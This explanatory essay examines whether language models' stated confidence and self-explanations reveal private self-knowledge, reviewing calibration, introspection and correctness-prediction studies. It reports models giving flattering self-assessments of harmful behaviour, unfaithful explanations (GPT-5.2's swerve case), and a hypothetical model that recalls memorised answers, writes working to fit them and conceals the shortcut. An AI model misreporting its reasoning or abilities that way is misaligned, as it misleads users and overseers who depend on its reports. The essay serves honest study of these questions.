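Psychologists have long doubted that people can observe their own uncertainty directly, so the contrast between people and models may be less sharp than it seems. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked to explain the choice, none of them mentioned its position, and they gave plausible reasons that could not have been the real ones.

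Confidence seems to work in a similar way. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, had people memorize short strings of letters, later recall as many letters as they could, and rate how likely they were to recognize the whole string. Their ratings rose with the number of letters that came to mind, whether or not the letters were right. People had no separate access to the contents of their memory, so they judged it by how much they could recall.

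People also base their confidence on how easily an answer comes to mind. In *Remembering Mistaken for Knowing*, Kelley and Lindsay (1993) showed people some answers before a general knowledge test. People later gave these answers faster and with more confidence, even when the answers were wrong.

Answers that come to mind easily are usually right, so ease of recall is a useful cue for confidence. It misleads people when a wrong answer comes easily, as when someone confidently names Sydney as the capital of Australia. This is much like a model's high confidence in an answer that merely looks plausible.

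Human and model confidence reports are therefore best compared as indirect readings of internal uncertainty. Kumaran draws a parallel with theories in which people construct confidence after making a choice, using cues such as fluency. We don't yet know which cues models use. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) review research on both and conclude that people and models can look quite similar in how they judge their own knowledge, but many differences remain.

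Some of the faults found in models may also exist in people. As Kumaran points out, studies of human confidence have not usually tested whether confidence predicts a later decision better than it predicts correctness. Researchers also cannot record everything in a person's brain and check what a confidence report leaves out. Models may look worse partly because their internal workings are much easier to inspect.

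*Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four chatbots on predictions about American football and the Oscars, a drawing game, trivia, and questions about university life. Both groups tended to be overconfident, and the chatbots' confidence was slightly more accurate overall. But people adjusted their estimates after doing a task, and the chatbots often did not. In the drawing game, Gemini recognized fewer than one of the 20 sketches on average. It had predicted about ten beforehand, and afterwards it estimated that it had got about 14 right.

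The chatbots in that study are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed. The gap fits the earlier result in which GPT-4o became far more overconfident about a set of hard questions after answering them. A person who struggles through 20 sketches remembers the difficulty and can use it as a cue. A chatbot can reread its answers in the conversation, but if they all look plausible, it has little reason to doubt them.

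A calibration reward depends on how accurate the model's stated confidence is, regardless of which cue produces it. A developer who wants stated confidence to reflect the model's own uncertainty should therefore check more than calibration. They could steer the internal uncertainty signal before and after training and measure how much the stated confidence changes each time. This would show whether the connection between the two had become stronger or weaker.

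## Can a self-report be well calibrated without self-knowledge?

Yes, a model can be perfectly calibrated by reporting its usual accuracy on each type of question, without examining the answer it has just given. Researchers have usually found that a model judges its own answers little or no better than another model does. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a self-report will reveal information that only the model has access to, but it matters little to a user who only wants to know how often to expect errors.

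### Calibration from question type alone

Suppose a model gets 90% of arithmetic questions and 40% of obscure history questions right, and training has taught it only these two figures about its accuracy. It reports 90% confidence after every arithmetic answer and 40% after every history answer. On a test with 500 questions of each type, it gets 450 arithmetic answers and 200 history answers right, so its expected calibration error is zero. Anyone who knew its past accuracy on each type could assign the same confidence levels by reading the questions.

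The model also separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well overall, with an AUROC of 0.77 across all 1,000 answers, compared with 0.69 for the main RLCR model on HotpotQA. It does so only because it gives arithmetic and history answers different confidence levels. Within each type, every answer gets the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5 and confidence can't distinguish the 50 wrong sums from the 450 right ones.

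Now suppose another model also gets 40% of the history questions right, but can tell when it remembers a fact firmly. It assigns 70% confidence to half of its history answers and 10% to the other half, and is right at exactly those rates. It is perfectly calibrated too, but its AUROC within history is 0.81. A user who wants only answers that are more likely right than wrong can keep half of this model's history answers, but none from the model that assigns 40% every time.

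The table shows what happens to the model that knows only its two figures when conditions change.

| Test | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Half arithmetic, half history | 0 | 0.77 |
| 90% arithmetic, 10% history | 0 | 0.68 |
| History only | 0 | 0.50 |
| Half and half, but harder sums (60% right) | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Half and half, but better at history (70% right) | 0.15 | 0.66 |

Changing the proportions of the two types does not harm calibration, because the model is still right on 90% of arithmetic questions and 40% of history questions. A model that had learned only its overall average, 65%, would be 20 points underconfident on the test with 90% arithmetic. Calibration fails when accuracy changes within a type, for example because the arithmetic gets harder or a developer gives the model a search engine that improves its history answers. The model keeps stating its old figures until someone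 grades new answers and retrains it.

For real models, a question's topic alone can provide much of the information needed to predict whether they will answer correctly. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, reduced each test question to a list of its names and nouns and gave the list to a model. They then trained a probe on the model's activations to predict whether it would answer the original question correctly. On TriviaQA, the probe kept 75% of the above-chance performance it had with the full question. On school mathematics, its performance fell to about chance, because words such as "savings account" give little information about how hard a calculation is.

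A model can also appear to know what it knows just by being right most of the time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in a separate prompt, whether they knew each answer. Gemini 3 Flash's yes or no matched its result on the question 90.7% of the time, the highest figure among three commercial models. But it got 92.7% of the questions right, so it would have done better by always saying yes. Its results imply that it said yes to 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched its results only 81.9% of the time but distinguished better between what it knew and what it didn't, saying yes to 84% of the questions it got right and 53% of those it got wrong.

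### How to test for privileged access

A system has privileged access when it knows something about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs does not. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example that you know whether you are hungry without having to observe your own behaviour.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a practical standard under which a model introspects only if it can learn about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. If the sleeper wakes up, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, this is not introspection, because anyone could have read the thermometer.

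In one experiment, four models judged their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game), then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" if the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if it had asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its sentence.

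The same kind of test works for confidence. Researchers record which questions Ann's model gets right, train both her model and Ben's on that record, and ask both to predict how Ann's model will do on new questions. If her model has useful private knowledge of its own abilities, it should predict better than Ben's. The two models should be about equally capable, since a stronger one may predict better just because it can answer the questions.

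A model that relies on public clues can look introspective if it isn't compared with an outside predictor. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text matched or beat the models. Singh and colleagues argue that even a real advantage over outsiders would not prove self-monitoring. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold has access to that quantity, but doesn't represent it as a state of its own. This objection matters less for calibration, because a confidence figure that reliably tracked a private signal would be useful even if the model didn't represent that signal as its own state.

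### Predicting right and wrong answers

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, compared how well Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B could predict which of Llama's answers were right on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When both models could see Llama's answers, Qwen's predictions were more accurate. But Qwen was also better at the exam itself, scoring 83.5% against Llama's 78.3%. To remove this advantage, the researchers hid the answers and had both models predict from the question alone whether Llama would get it right. Llama's predictions were then 77.6% accurate, and Qwen's were 78.2% accurate.

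This result is evidence against a large private advantage, but the test could easily miss a small one. Llama got about 78% of the questions right, so a predictor that always predicted "right" would have been about as accurate as either model. Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern with other model families and without any training.

Ashuach and colleagues looked for a private signal in the activations, rather than the predictions, of three models with seven to nine billion weights each. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. One probe used the model's own activations as it read the question, and the others used different models' activations for the same question. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage.

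The researchers suspected that agreement between models was hiding an advantage in predicting a model's success from its own internal signs. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Signs in one model that it will succeed are therefore good evidence that another will too, even if they contain nothing specific to the other model. To remove the effect of this agreement, the researchers tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

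On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its results better than another model's did, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The improvement closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. On mathematics, the model's own activations still had no advantage. This difference makes sense because whether a model remembers a fact depends on what that model learned in training, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies mostly in the problem itself. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, as expected if it came from memory retrieval.

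The private signal is weak. In a version of the test that also included a larger model, the original three models' own activations beat the best outside probe on TriviaQA by only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. Judging from the reported figures, the AUROC for those activations was roughly 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, barely better than chance. The test also exaggerates the practical benefit, because it uses only questions on which signs of another model's success are misleading, and nobody can identify those questions without an answer key. The test is good evidence that some private information exists, but that information hardly helped on the ordinary mix of questions.

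### Explaining and predicting behaviour

The best evidence for privileged access comes from explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked them to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it.

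The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors the predictors made without them. (If predictors are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has removed 30% of their errors.) To test whether any sensible explanation would help as much, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In every family, the models' own explanations removed more errors than the substitutes did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For example, the GPT-5 models' own explanations removed 35.9% of the errors, and the substitutes removed 31.7%.

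A model's own account therefore added something, but most of the benefit came from what any capable model could have written. Some of the advantage may come from reasoning the model wrote out before answering. The Gemma 3 models, which don't reason this way, had the smallest advantage, although it was still statistically clear.

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong conclusion. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve into the men.

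Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, got a less favourable result when they asked models about their general tendencies. One of their nine evaluations measured, for each of many exam subjects, how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back. The model predicted these rates, and the researchers scored it by the correlation between its predictions and the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean the predictions were no help in telling which subjects had higher rates.

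When twelve versions of models from six companies predicted their own behavior from only a description of the situation, the average correlation was +0.04. It rose to +0.19 when the researchers showed each model its measured rates in other situations. But an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, reached +0.28 with the same record. The analyst's advantage was about 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.19). Some of that advantage may come from the analyst's greater ability, since half of the twelve were small or medium-sized models, but the results show no sign that the models had useful private knowledge.

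Another comparison kept the predictor the same and changed only whom the question was about. When models were shown the exact test questions, their predictions of their own behaviour had a correlation of +0.24 with what they did. Their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour slightly better, at +0.28, though this difference was not statistically significant. The one clear effect of asking about the model itself was more flattering answers. When models had only a description of the situation, their estimates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

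### Why the results differ

The studies gave outsiders very different amounts of information. In the explanation study by Mayne and colleagues, the substitute explanation came from a model that was explaining its own decision and had no record of the other model's behavior. Blandfort and Pawar's analyst had such a record. Xiao and colleagues trained the outsider on thousands of the other model's right and wrong answers. A model's advantage over outsiders may therefore come from knowing its own habits, which an outsider can learn from enough examples.

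The tasks also require different kinds of knowledge. The factors that led a model to one diagnosis were present in the computation that produced it. But as Blandfort and Pawar point out, a tendency to give in to pressure across 50 subjects doesn't appear in any single computation, so a model may have nothing to inspect when someone asks about it. Confidence in an answer is more like the diagnosis because it concerns one computation, but calibration only measures whether stated confidence matches accuracy on average.

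An experiment in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the outsider's record matters more than the type of task. The researchers looked for odd behaviour in individual responses and edited the prompts to test what caused it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code that calculated a random number. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts when the two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

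The researchers trained two models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. The trained models became about as good at this as Claude Opus 4.8, which is much stronger than at least one of the two and worked from the same transcripts without special training. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on each other's behaviour as well as their own, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. This task concerned single responses, as in the explanation study, but a model's advantage in predicting itself disappeared once the other model had learned from the same examples.

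Experiments of this kind have had mixed results. Ashuach and colleagues describe a study by Binder and colleagues in which models trained on their own behaviour predicted their hypothetical choices better than outside models could. This advantage was mostly limited to simple tasks. Together, the results suggest that models have a little private knowledge of themselves, which helps most when an outsider has no track record to learn from.

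### When an outside predictor is enough

A hospital that wants to know which of a model's answers to send to a doctor has no reason to care whether the warning comes from the model or from a separate program. It can choose between the model's self-report and an outside predictor by comparing their cost and accuracy.

Xiao and colleagues built such a predictor by training Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models. It predicted whether the answers of the much larger Llama3-70B were correct with an AUROC of 0.85 and an ECE of 0.025. Llama's own confidence, measured by the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was right, had an AUROC of 0.58 and an ECE of 0.20. This comparison favours Qwen3-8B, because nobody had trained Llama for this task. But Qwen3-8B also predicted the correctness of its own answers better after training on all eight models' answers than after training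 only on its own, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.84. The training on eight models used about eight times as many examples, so the variety of models may not be the only reason for the improvement.

An outside predictor can become miscalibrated when the questions change, just like the model that had only its scores for arithmetic and history. When Xiao and colleagues took a predictor trained on exam questions and applied it to TriviaQA, it still ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896. But its percentages were less accurate, with an ECE of 0.105 instead of 0.023. Adjusting them using graded answers from 5% of the new data lowered the ECE to 0.031.

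A developer can make that adjustment without changing the model that answers the questions. Training the model on its own record is riskier. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models and found that it improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour the models were predicting, so the trained models were partly describing how they had behaved before training.

Self-reports still have practical advantages. They don't require a second model, and a user can ask follow-up questions. They may also do better where nobody has graded the model's past answers, as with a new kind of task, although a self-report trained on old tasks may not transfer well either.

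### When only the model knows

A model's confidence can be well calibrated without telling the user how it got its answers. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 mathematics problems, but it had seen ten of those 90 in training, so it recalled the answers and wrote working to fit them. If it states 90% confidence on every problem, it is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its reports which ten answers it recalled. A user who wants to know whether it can solve new problems would be misled about its ability.

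A calibration reward would not correct this, because the grader checks only whether the final answer is right. Better discrimination would not correct it either. A recalled answer is very likely to be right, so a model that detected the recall would earn a higher reward by stating 99% confidence, without having to report where the answer came from. An outside predictor might learn that about one in ten problems of this kind is familiar to the model, but it couldn't easily tell whether this problem was.

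Calibration on graded questions is weak evidence that a model would report a shortcut. Rewarding confessions comes closer to what the user wants, if the grader can check them. Karvonen and colleagues point out that self-explanations are most valuable when no other method can check them. Researchers also have the least evidence about whether to trust them in those cases.

A more informative test would change what the model knows without changing what an outsider sees. Park and colleagues did something similar when they taught models invented facts and then trained them, on ordinary trivia, to say whether they knew an answer. The training also made the models better at recognizing which of the invented facts they knew, although it included no questions about those facts. The models could not have worked this out from past scores on real trivia. Park and colleagues did not compare the models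 with an outside predictor, so the experiment doesn't establish privileged access, but it makes it less likely that the models relied purely on how familiar a topic was.

A developer could extend the idea to shortcuts by having one copy of a model learn the answers to certain problems in advance, while another copy does not. Both copies would then solve the problems and say whether they had worked out the answers or recalled them. If their solutions were similar but only the copy that had learned the answers reported recalling them, its report would depend on something not visible in the solutions.

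### Does human training face the same objection?

Human calibration training faces the same objection. Trainees can become well calibrated by learning that they are right about 75% of the time when they feel a certain level of confidence, or even that they are bad at estimating city populations. Neither Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees nor Kelly and Mandel's analysts showed any sign of becoming better judges of what they knew. Park and colleagues note that people may also report low confidence because a question looks difficult, regardless of what they know about it.

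The human training studies described here did not test for privileged access either. The researchers could have given a trainee's colleague the same questions and the trainee's past results, then asked the colleague to predict which new answers the trainee would get right. If the colleague did as well as the trainee, the trainee's good calibration would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

But this objection matters little for human calibration training, which aims to produce accurate probabilities. An intelligence agency doesn't mind if analysts arrive at them by consulting their past scores. Chang and colleagues even taught forecasters to use base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past.

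A trainee who looked up an answer would know it and could say so, but calibration training neither teaches nor tests this kind of honesty. An analyst's calibration score is therefore not evidence that the analyst would admit to copying a colleague's estimate.
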